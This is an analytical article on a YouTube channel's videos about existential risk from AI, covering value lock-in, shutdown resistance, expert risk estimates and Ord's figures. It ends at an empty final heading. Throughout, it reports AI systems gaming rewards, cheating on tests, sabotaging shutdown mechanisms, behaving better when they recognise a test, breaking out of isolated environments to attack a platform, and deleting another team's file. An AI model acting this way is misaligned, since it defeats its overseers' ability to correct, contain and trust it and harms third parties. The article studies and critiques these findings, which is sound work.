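# A Happier World's videos on existential risk from artificial intelligence

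## The channel and the videos that discuss AI

A Happier World is a small YouTube channel about major problems, such as poverty, pandemics and the treatment of farmed animals, and what viewers can do to help. Jeroen Willems, a filmmaker who lives in Brussels, published its first video in November 2020. He takes his subjects from effective altruism (EA). In *William MacAskill*, the podcaster Lex Fridman describes this movement as using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible with one's time and money.

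Artificial intelligence is a minor subject for the channel. Only *What Are The Biggest Threats To Humanity?* (the threats video) discusses it at length, in one segment. *What is value lock-in?* (the lock-in video) has a shorter passage on it, and two later videos have a few sentences each.

Willems studied audiovisual arts, specialising in television, at RITCS, an arts college in Brussels. The channel's first video was part of his master's project. He had been active in Belgian EA groups since 2016. He introduces himself on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, as an organiser for EA Belgium and a YouTuber. He makes the videos for people aged 16 to 35 who are interested in science and in improving other people's lives. By spring 2024 he had made 14 long videos and 26 short ones, and was writing, hosting, filming and editing them himself.

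The first five long videos are about pandemics, a deadly animal, global poverty, farmed animals and climate change. A series of seven videos followed on *What We Owe The Future*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism. MacAskill argues that people alive today should care about the very long-term future and can influence it. The two videos that discuss AI in any detail belong to this series.

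Willems began the series on 16 August 2022, the day the book came out, and hoped to release a video every week, but finishing it took him until April 2023. His announcements on the EA Forum's *Video* page are dated 27 October 2022 for the lock-in video and 31 January 2023 for the threats video. The script of the threats video is older than its release. The presenters say "this year" to mean 2022, and Willems breaks in once as "future me" to add news about pandemic monitoring. When the presenters talk about the latest AI systems, they mean those of mid-2022.

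The lock-in script is about 1,100 words long, which would take six or seven minutes to read aloud at an ordinary pace. The threats script is about 4,440 words long and would take 25 to 30 minutes. The channel's average video lasts 11 minutes 40 seconds. Sarah Emminghaus helped write both scripts.

### What is value lock-in?

A Happier World defines value lock-in as one set of values beating its rivals and then staying in place for a very long time. Willems's main example is Confucianism. Several schools of thought competed in China during the centuries of war before 221 BC. Confucians taught respect for parents and obedience to rulers. Legalists thought people were selfish and wanted heavy punishments and a powerful state to keep them in order. The Mohists, the Confucians' main rivals, held that people should care about others as much as about themselves and do whatever benefits the most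 people.

In 221 BC the state of Qin, under Legalist influence, conquered the rest of China and cracked down on the competing schools. The dynasty fell fifteen years later. Confucianism became the popular ideology, and according to Willems, every later dynasty embraced it until the last one ended in 1912. The Communist Party suppressed Confucianism from 1949, but it stayed popular and is now reviving. Willems gives Christianity and Islam as further examples because the Bible and the Quran are still best-sellers.

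This account simplifies the history and gets some of it wrong (Confucius lived before the Warring States period, and the early Han emperors took decades to make his teaching official), but the errors barely affect the point. Confucian values did last for some two thousand years without advanced technology to maintain them. The same story also includes a lock-in that failed quickly, since the Qin defeated every rival but then ruled for only 15 years. Values seem able to last a very long time and still lose their influence when the regime behind them falls. A future lock-in would be worse than the old ones if nothing could end it, and this is where AI should enter the argument.

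Willems first explains why lock-in would be bad even if the winning values were our own. People today find many values of 50 or 200 years ago abhorrent, and people in the future will probably feel the same about many of ours. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that nobody should try to lock in today's Western values, and that people should spend a lot of time working out what is right.

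Willems then takes from the book three ways values could get locked in: a world government, the colonisation of space, and the development of powerful AI. He doesn't explain the first two. Presumably a world government would leave no rival state where other values could survive, and the first settlers of space could spread their values wherever they went.

He calls AI "perhaps the scariest". He says existing AI is narrow, good at single tasks such as chess. Once AI exceeds human abilities in every domain, which he says might be fairly soon, he sees a "massive risk" that the wrong values get locked in, "perhaps by the AI somehow imposing them on us". A few sentences later he says that he and his co-writer are not sure this would really happen and that "it sounds a bit ridiculous".

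The whole passage, hedges included, is under 200 words, and it mostly relies on the word "somehow" instead of explaining how an AI would impose values or whose values they would be. They could be values the AI picked up in training, or those of a government or company it faithfully serves. Willems also doesn't mention durability, which would connect AI to his Chinese example. Rulers die and their successors change their minds, but software can be copied exactly and kept running, so a regime that used it in place of officials and police would avoid some of the usual causes of collapse. Adding this point makes the worry sound much less ridiculous, although it still depends on AI far more capable than the chess programs he mentions. His description of AI as narrow was already slightly out of date in October 2022. In the threats video three months later, the presenters describe Gato, a system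 from Google's DeepMind lab that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. General-purpose models have since made the description obsolete.

#### Do social media algorithms already impose values?

Willems says this is already happening "to some degree" through social media algorithms. He gives no evidence in the lock-in video, but the threats video discusses the subject at greater length, so readers can check the claim against it.

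The presenters explain there that Facebook, YouTube and similar companies use AI to recommend whatever will keep people watching, because this increases advertising revenue. The algorithms don't take into account whether a viewer is learning something or being radicalised. The presenters blame these algorithms for a rise in self-harm and suicide among girls since about 2011, an increase in depression, and polarisation that has "skyrocketed".

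This is weak evidence of cause, because it compares before and after, and many other things changed after 2011, including smartphones. Even if the claim is true, lock-in means that one set of values wins, so algorithms that polarise a society by moving people's values further apart push it away from the situation Willems warns about, at least at the level of the whole society. Inside one political camp they might well harden opinion, which would be a small, local version of lock-in. On the presenters' account, the companies want clicks and are not using the algorithms to spread a moral outlook.

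One remark in the threats video fits the idea of lock-in better. The presenters say the situation is now difficult to reverse because the companies earn so much from it. A way of making money has become entrenched, and it has side effects on what people believe. This is a reasonable worry, and it shows how a system can get stuck in a state that nobody chose, though it is not an example of an AI imposing values on anyone.

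#### The remedies and the paradox

Willems wants people to stay open-minded for as long as possible, to keep the wrong values from winning. He recommends free speech and a marketplace of ideas, because no school of thought wins easily while many are flourishing. He also likes ideological charter cities, autonomous communities that try out their own laws, so that a bad policy is easy to undo. Marxists, environmentalists and anarchists could each have one. His example is Shenzhen, where China set up a special economic zone in 1979 with more liberal economic rules than the rest of the country. Average yearly income there grew two-hundredfold in forty years, he says, and the experiment inspired reforms elsewhere in China. More open borders would help too, since people could move to the countries whose values they prefer.

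Shenzhen is a good example of a policy experiment but a doubtful example of moral diversity, because the zone tested economic rules under a government that allowed no competition over who should rule. It is harder to say whether a state would tolerate a city that rejected its basic values, as an anarchist city presumably would.

A bigger problem is that these remedies have little to do with AI. Free speech, charter cities and migration all maintain competition between human communities, which would help somewhat against a world government, or at least against one forming too early. But a charter city is no better protected than anywhere else against a machine that can override human institutions. Willems names AI as the scariest route but offers nothing that would block it. At most, open debate might lead people to decide more carefully what sort of AI to build.

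Finally, Willems names some values that already help societies to improve: reason, reflection and empathy. He admits it is a paradox that preventing lock-in then means locking in values like these, and he is happy to accept it. The paradox seems mild for reason and reflection, because a society firmly committed to reconsidering its views has not settled what it will conclude. But empathy is already part of a moral view. Caring about people outside one's own circle is close to what the Mohists taught, and the Legalists would have thought it a poor way to run a state. So Willems does want some of the answers fixed in advance, and he doesn't say how to choose them.

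### The threats video

Willems ended the AI passage by promising to say more in the next video, which was on existential threats. He co-hosted it with Yusuf, who has his own YouTube channel, and Chelsea Parks, who posts circus performances on TikTok and Instagram. They begin with asteroids and other natural dangers, briefly explain why they are cautiously optimistic about climate change, and then discuss nuclear war, pandemics, AI and war between great powers. AI gets about 1,820 words, or 41% of the script, more than twice as much as either nuclear war or pandemics.

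The presenters measure all these dangers by the risk of existential catastrophe, a term they take from *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. It means an event that wipes out humanity or destroys its long-term potential, for instance by making it impossible to rebuild civilisation or by guaranteeing a future dystopia. Of the threats discussed, AI gets the most time in the video, and Ord gives it the highest probability of causing such a catastrophe.

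In the AI segment, the presenters also mention the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems do what people want them to do. They say that developers of broad systems such as Gato ultimately aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do anything a human can do. The presenters' main worry is that an AGI with badly specified goals would resist being switched off.

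That is a different danger from the one in the lock-in video. Permanent rule by bad values would count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, as a form of dystopia, but the presenters never come back to it. The difference matters because solutions to the two dangers can conflict. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is aligned from the owner's point of view, but it would also be an excellent tool for an owner who wanted to lock in a set of values.

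### AI in the channel's other videos

The first video of the series, *Should We Help Future People?*, is about how many people may live in the future and why they matter. It does not discuss AI, and neither does *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, which the channel released in February 2023. Willems refers back to the threats video there, but the modern dangers he highlights are climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

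The March 2023 video *Will Technology Keep Progressing?* presents AI as a possible solution to slowing technological progress. It cites an estimate by economists at Stanford and the London School of Economics that each doubling of technological advancement takes four times as much research effort as the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, the next would take 40 and the one after that 160, unless more people did research. But the world's population will probably stop growing. Willems suggests that smarter-than-human machines could do the research instead. He adds that they come with "a big risk" and refers viewers to the threats video for an explanation.

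The last video of the series, from April 2023, gives Willems's own opinion of the book. He thinks the most obvious way to improve the long-term future is to prevent extinction threats such as pandemics and AI. He would rather work on global poverty or farmed animals than on value lock-in, because those problems are more tractable. This is a little odd next to the lock-in video, which presented AI as the scariest way for lock-in to happen, since work on AI would then presumably also be work on lock-in. Still, viewers can tell that he takes extinction from AI more seriously than lock-in through AI.

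At the end of the AI segment in the threats video, one of the presenters (probably Yusuf, since the closing credits send viewers to his channel) said that "this channel and also my personal channel, Leveller" would likely make more videos on the topic. No full-length AI video is known to have followed on A Happier World by late 2026. Willems had produced 14 long videos by spring 2024: the 12 he lists in *A Happier World videos and transcripts*, one on sentientism from August 2023, and one on lead poisoning from that December. None of those made after the threats video is about AI. His next long project, on monitoring wastewater for new diseases, took around two years, partly because his grant had run out and he was looking for a job. The EA Forum page, with entries up to March 2026, has no further AI video from the channel. Willems's list leaves out the short videos, so one of them may mention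 AI.

In an undated comment on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, Willems wrote that he was "very worried" that the AI company Anthropic might increase p(doom) by joining the race to AGI. The term p(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

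## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

In the AI segment of the threats video, A Happier World makes an argument in six steps, although the presenters don't number them:

1. People who design AI systems often give them goals that differ from what they really want.
2. Such mistakes already do serious harm, through social media.
3. AI will become general and far more capable than people.
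4. A sufficiently intelligent system will resist shutdown and seek power, whatever its task.
5. Safeguards that people write will fail against something much smarter than they are.
6. So powerful AI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion does not depend on the claim about social media, which is there only to show that the problem exists outside games. The other claims depend on one another. A system with bad goals would be little more than a nuisance if people could simply switch it off. And if designers always managed to specify what they wanted, a system that persisted in its task would at least have the right task.

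### Misstated goals in games and in current AI agents

The presenters' first example is a program by Tom Murphy that played games for the NES, Nintendo's 1980s console. They say Murphy trained an AI to score as many points as possible, and it paused Tetris just before losing. According to Murphy's paper, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), the program derived its goal from a short recording of him playing each game, rather than being told to maximise points. It searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for numbers that tended to rise as he played, on the assumption that winning always makes some number go up. It then tried many sequences of button presses on a simulated console and kept the ones that raised those numbers.

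The program played Tetris badly. It stacked pieces as fast as it could, probably because placing a piece earns a few points. It never completed a line, and it paused right before the piece that would have ended the game. It used pausing more cleverly in Bubble Bobble, where it waited about a thousand frames until a promising sequence of moves turned up, then resumed and killed three monsters.

The presenters blame such cases on badly specified goals, not incompetence. This is partly right for the Tetris program, but it was also terrible at the game (Murphy calls its placement of pieces "worse than random"). The program inferred its goal from a person's behaviour instead of being given one. That makes the real program a better analogy for current AI than the presenters' version, since developers now train models partly on human examples and judgements.

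The racing boat is a clearer example, and the presenters describe it accurately. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progressing around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit each one. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards along the way make a task easier to learn but can change which behaviour scores best.

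The presenters don't mention that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's post, thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. Clark and Amodei also warned that such methods could have faults of their own.

Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, when a system scores well on the stated goal in a way its designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* analyses mathematically to what extent better goals can prevent it. The paper concerns proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a true goal, as points are for racing. A proxy is safe if raising its score can never lower the true score. Across all possible ways of behaving, including random mixtures, a useful proxy is safe only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true goal does. Safe proxies do exist when a system can choose among only a limited number of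 behaviours. Loopholes therefore nearly always exist in principle, but whether training will find them remains an open question.

Some AI agents still cheat often in tests. The security company Gray Swan gives agents 25 ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

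This wide spread suggests that cheating depends a lot on how a company trains its models, which is more hopeful than anything in the video. But models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) tentatively found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one rigged task, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark.

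### The recommender example

Researchers have tested the presenters' claims about depression and polarisation more directly than a comparison of the years before and after 2011 can.

The results on polarisation are mixed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) found that Facebook and Instagram users given a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) did find an effect on X. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts hostile to the other party up or down users' feeds, and people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.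 So an algorithm can make people somewhat more hostile, depending on what it promotes, but turning it off doesn't necessarily help, because a chronological feed also contains many hostile posts.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied Facebook's spread across American colleges from 2004 to 2006 and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. This supports the presenters' suspicion of social media but not their explanation, since Facebook did not yet have the kind of algorithm they blame. The economists think students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

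*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports that people paid to leave one of the platforms for six weeks before the 2020 election had a slight improvement in mood, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Neither study establishes what happened to teenage girls, the group that worries the presenters most. "It's making us miserable" is too strong for this evidence, though "it's making some of us a bit less happy" would be fair.

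Another weakness of the example is that it doesn't really show designers failing to get what they wanted. An algorithm that maximises watch time does what the company wanted, and the company profits, so the conflict is between the company and its users.

A much better example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. As in the boat race, the AI was trying to game its score, but this time there was a real victim. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments that summer.

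Most misbehaviour is much less dramatic. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, of which an AI classifier rated 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about disasters than small annoyances.

### General and more capable AI

The presenters support their claim about progress with two systems from 2022, Gato and the image generator DALL-E 2, and with the opinions of researchers. Later developments have supported this part of the argument better than the rest, at least on the generality of AI systems. The presenters also say that a future AI might do hundreds of years of research in months, but give no support for that figure.

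The videos skip a step between an AI being capable and an AI resisting shutdown. To resist shutdown, a system must pursue a goal over many steps and keep track of what could get in its way. A system can be very capable without doing this. DALL-E 2, for example, makes a picture and stops. In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that companies would build many systems that pursue goals in this way, but they now sell AI agents as ordinary products.

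The presenters also expect today's alignment problems to get worse as AI improves. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking exercises, with 475 runs each. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6%. The news site CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. That counts against the idea that smarter models cheat more, but it is only mildly reassuring because a more capable system can do more damage each time it cheats.

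### Would a capable AI resist shutdown?

The presenters explain this step, the most important one, with a line from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to bring someone coffee. If a person switches it off on the way, the coffee won't arrive. A robot that understands this has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death or a built-in survival instinct. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for almost any task. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means.

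The presenters rightly stress that none of this requires consciousness, but they overstate the argument when they claim that "any sufficiently intelligent system" will act this way, and that staying on and gaining power will "always" help with any task. A system whose task is to shut itself down at five o'clock gains nothing from staying on past five. A chess program can beat every human without having any information about its off switch. Even the coffee robot might do better to accept a brief shutdown than to resist and fail.

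The writers who developed the idea stated it more carefully. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), called these tendencies drives that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that they would be useful across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), criticizes machines that are certain of their objectives. He thinks the solution is to build machines that are unsure what people want.

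Russell and three colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value *U* to the person it works for. It can go ahead, which is worth the average of *U*; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and let the person decide. A sensible person allows the plan if *U* is positive and switches the robot off otherwise, so proposing the plan is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the other two options.

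Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 6, so the robot has an incentive to keep the off switch working. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the person often makes mistakes. The presenters say researchers haven't figured out how to program an AI that wouldn't prevent its own shutdown. That was true in practice, but they left out Russell's partial theoretical answer.

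The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow criticises the general claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines agents whose desires are picked at random and asks which choices they would tend to make. They tend to keep their desires intact and to prefer options that leave them more choices later. But he finds no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the argument gives only weak support to a prediction of catastrophe.

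Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) is in effect a reply. He agrees that the idea often predicts little unless one knows what an agent wants, because it may be unclear which of its options gives it more power. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents the presenters worry about. Developers also don't pick goals at random, and they train agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles. This could make the tendency stronger or weaker than in Gallow's model.

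Experiments give the worry some support. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave thirteen models a simple task and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Several sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and some did so even when explicitly told to leave it alone. The models differed a lot, and small changes in the wording of the prompt affected the results. It is therefore much closer to the truth to say that some current AI systems will resist shutdown unless their developers prevent it than to say that any sufficiently intelligent system will. The argument doesn't require every system to resist, since one powerful system with the wrong goals might be enough.

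The presenters also say that people might be unable to turn AI off because they have come to depend on it, as they depend on the internet. This could happen even if the AI didn't seek power, and it seems quite likely, but the presenters give it only one sentence.

### The cancer example

The presenters say that an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer might "literally satisfy that goal by killing all humans". Many viewers in 2026 will find this silly, because any chatbot can explain that someone who asks for a cancer cure wants the patients to live. An AI capable of killing everyone would surely understand this too.

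The usual reply is that understanding a goal differs from pursuing it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what lawmakers intended and still use the loophole. Rob Bensinger made this point about AI in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. It was speculation at the time, but there are now relevant experiments.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes one example, in which the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 to win against Stockfish, a chess engine it could not beat. The model hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won normally. It presumably knew that editing the file that stores the board is not a legitimate way to win at chess.

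*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test of whether o3 had learned to do what its developers wanted or what was rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers. The two usually coincide, so ordinary behaviour can't show which it learned. The researchers took early and late snapshots from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Then they gave every copy a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

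With the early snapshot, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the other copy. With the late snapshot, the rates were 87% and 9%. The model had become much more sensitive to what it thought the grader would reward, and it often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning. This is good evidence that a model can know what its developers want and do something else. It is weaker evidence about released products, which do get safety training.

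The presenters' example of how the cancer project could go wrong is extreme. An AI that mainly aimed to satisfy its grader would be more likely to fake the trial results than kill the patients, at least while people could still check. Højmark and colleagues warn that in the most extreme case such a system might try to seize control of the scoring itself, which would be much closer to the presenters' scenario.

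### Would safeguards fail?

The presenters imagine people adding one rule after another to control an AI. If they forbid it to kill, it builds another AI to do the killing. If they forbid that too, it bribes or blackmails people. This is a good argument against relying on a list of prohibitions, but developers have other methods. They can keep a system off the internet, limit its permissions, or have other AIs check its work. If those AIs are as clever as the system, they are not outmatched in the way a human rule-writer would be.

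However, catching a cheat does not always stop other agents from learning it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third cheated before there was any teammate's work to copy. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated anyway, and after seeing an accepted one, nearly all did.

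Isolation has also failed, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. None of the agents involved was vastly smarter than the engineers who built the barriers, which suggests that barriers would be less reliable against a system that is. People discovered the break-in afterwards and could respond, but the presenters worry about a system that does irreparable damage before anyone can react. No incident so far has tested that scenario.

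### Misuse and deception during training

The segment covers only AI that fails to do what people want. The presenters don't discuss AI that does exactly what a terrorist or a dictator wants, although they warn in the pandemics segment that malicious people could engineer diseases. Such people could misuse an AI even if its goals were stated correctly and it didn't resist being shut down. Gray Swan measures this risk separately, by testing how often an attacker can trick a model into helping with biological weapons. Single attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon.

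They also leave out deception during training. Viewers may wonder why developers wouldn't notice an AI's bad goals and correct them before release. The presenters do imagine an AI that secretly copies itself after people think they have stopped it, but by then it is already loose. Alignment researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves perfectly during training and testing because it expects its developers to change it otherwise, then pursues its own goal after release. If this happened, passing the tests would be weak evidence that the system had good goals.

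## How likely and how soon: the estimates and experts cited

A Happier World relies mainly on Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. The presenters add that many AI experts think the risk is "much, much higher", and that some put it "closer to 50% or more". They don't name these experts or mention a survey. They take their timelines from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events. Its users expected general AI around 2040 and a weaker version by 2027. The presenters also say that fewer than a thousand people work on AI safety.

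### Ord's 1 in 10

Ord published his estimate in *The Precipice* in 2020. Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction* explains that he combined two opinions. According to Ord, the typical AI expert saw about a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century. Experts working on alignment thought that if it came, humanity had an 80% chance of surviving and keeping control of its future. Multiplying 50% by the remaining 20% gives Ord's estimate of 10%.

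The 80% comes from people who chose to work on the problem, presumably because they worry about it. The 50% now looks low. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which even the sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Replacing Ord's 50% with 90% would raise his estimate to 18%, if nothing else had changed.

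In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord pointed out in 2024 that the leading AI systems had once been game-playing agents trained to win no matter what their opponent did. Language models are not inherently agents, and they are trained on a vast amount of writing about human values, so he thought the challenge was now to make them care about those values. He also thought the race between AI developers had got worse because the largest companies on Earth had joined it. Ord expected that people could turn language models into agents, and companies have since done so, which makes his point that they are not inherently agents less reassuring.

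Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), the EA Forum user MichaelA finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and complains that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The term may or may not include an AI that faithfully serves a dictator. Ord has a separate category that includes dystopias, so the lock-in of bad values through AI could belong in either category.

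### How the total reaches 1 in 6

At the end of the video, the presenters give Ord's total for all existential risks as 1 in 6. This is higher than a viewer would get by combining the figures they quote earlier.

| Risk over the next century | Ord's estimate | Quoted in the video? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
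| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | No |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | No |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | No |

If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is found by multiplying the chances of escaping each one. For the five risks the presenters quote, this is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999, or about 0.868. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 13%, or 1 in 7.6. Including the other four risks raises it to 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which is close to Ord's 1 in 6.

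The presenters report the total correctly, but about a quarter of it comes from dangers they don't discuss, such as nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments and things nobody has thought of yet. They do mention great power war, which Ord doesn't list separately in his table because it mainly makes the other risks worse.

AI contributes far more to the total than any other risk in the video. The other four quoted risks add up to only 3.5%, or about 1 in 28, so anyone who thinks Ord is badly wrong about AI should also reject his total of 1 in 6. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay disputing Ord's claim that this century is unusually dangerous, notes that AI accounts for about ten of his seventeen percentage points.

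### Do many AI experts put the risk much higher?

The best evidence on this comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

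Half of these researchers gave a figure no higher than 5%, half of Ord's. But few of them dismissed the risk. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2022 survey also had a median of 5%, as a commenter notes on a forecasting question by DismalScientist (2024), so the presenters could have cited that figure when they made the video.

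"Some closer to 50% or more" is true. The claim that many experts go "much, much higher" than 10% describes AI safety specialists better than AI researchers in general. The presenters may have been thinking of something like *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people. Their estimates were high compared with most earlier ones, especially among staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest and most pessimistic groups in the field.

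Answers also depend heavily on who is asked and how. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience was asked a slightly different version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began, and the average answer was 50.5%. At the other extreme, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own worries. Few people bring up extinction unprompted, but they could still give it a 5% chance when asked. Intelligibberish also reports that only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the video's most important step. Many experts may therefore have rejected the conclusion without considering the argument, although people who study the argument closely may do so because they already find it convincing.

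*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives the answers of 241 models to the same survey question. The median answer was 10%, the same as Ord's estimate, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the models were trained on human writing, probably including Ord's.

The newest survey of AI researchers, from November 2026, suggests that worry has spread. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This finding is about policy, so it doesn't provide a new probability to replace the 5% estimate.

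### Worried and sceptical experts in 2026

Several prominent researchers now give estimates that fit the presenters' description. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, sees more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

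Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they cover different outcomes and periods. The same applies to two older figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), neither of which necessarily refers to extinction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

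Sceptics often doubt extinction in particular. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote after GPT-4 came out that he found it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which everyone dies. People are resourceful and live all over the planet, and Covid killed only about one in a thousand of them. This is a fair point about accidents and diseases, but the presenters are arguing about a system that might seek out the survivors, which a virus doesn't do. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that speculation about the future distracts from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be a good reason to work on those problems, but it doesn't make the speculative ones less likely.

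The lowest estimates come from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the median expert gave 6%. The superforecasters' figure for extinction through AI alone was about 0.4%, according to a comment on *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*.

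### The 0.12% figure and the meaning of p(doom)

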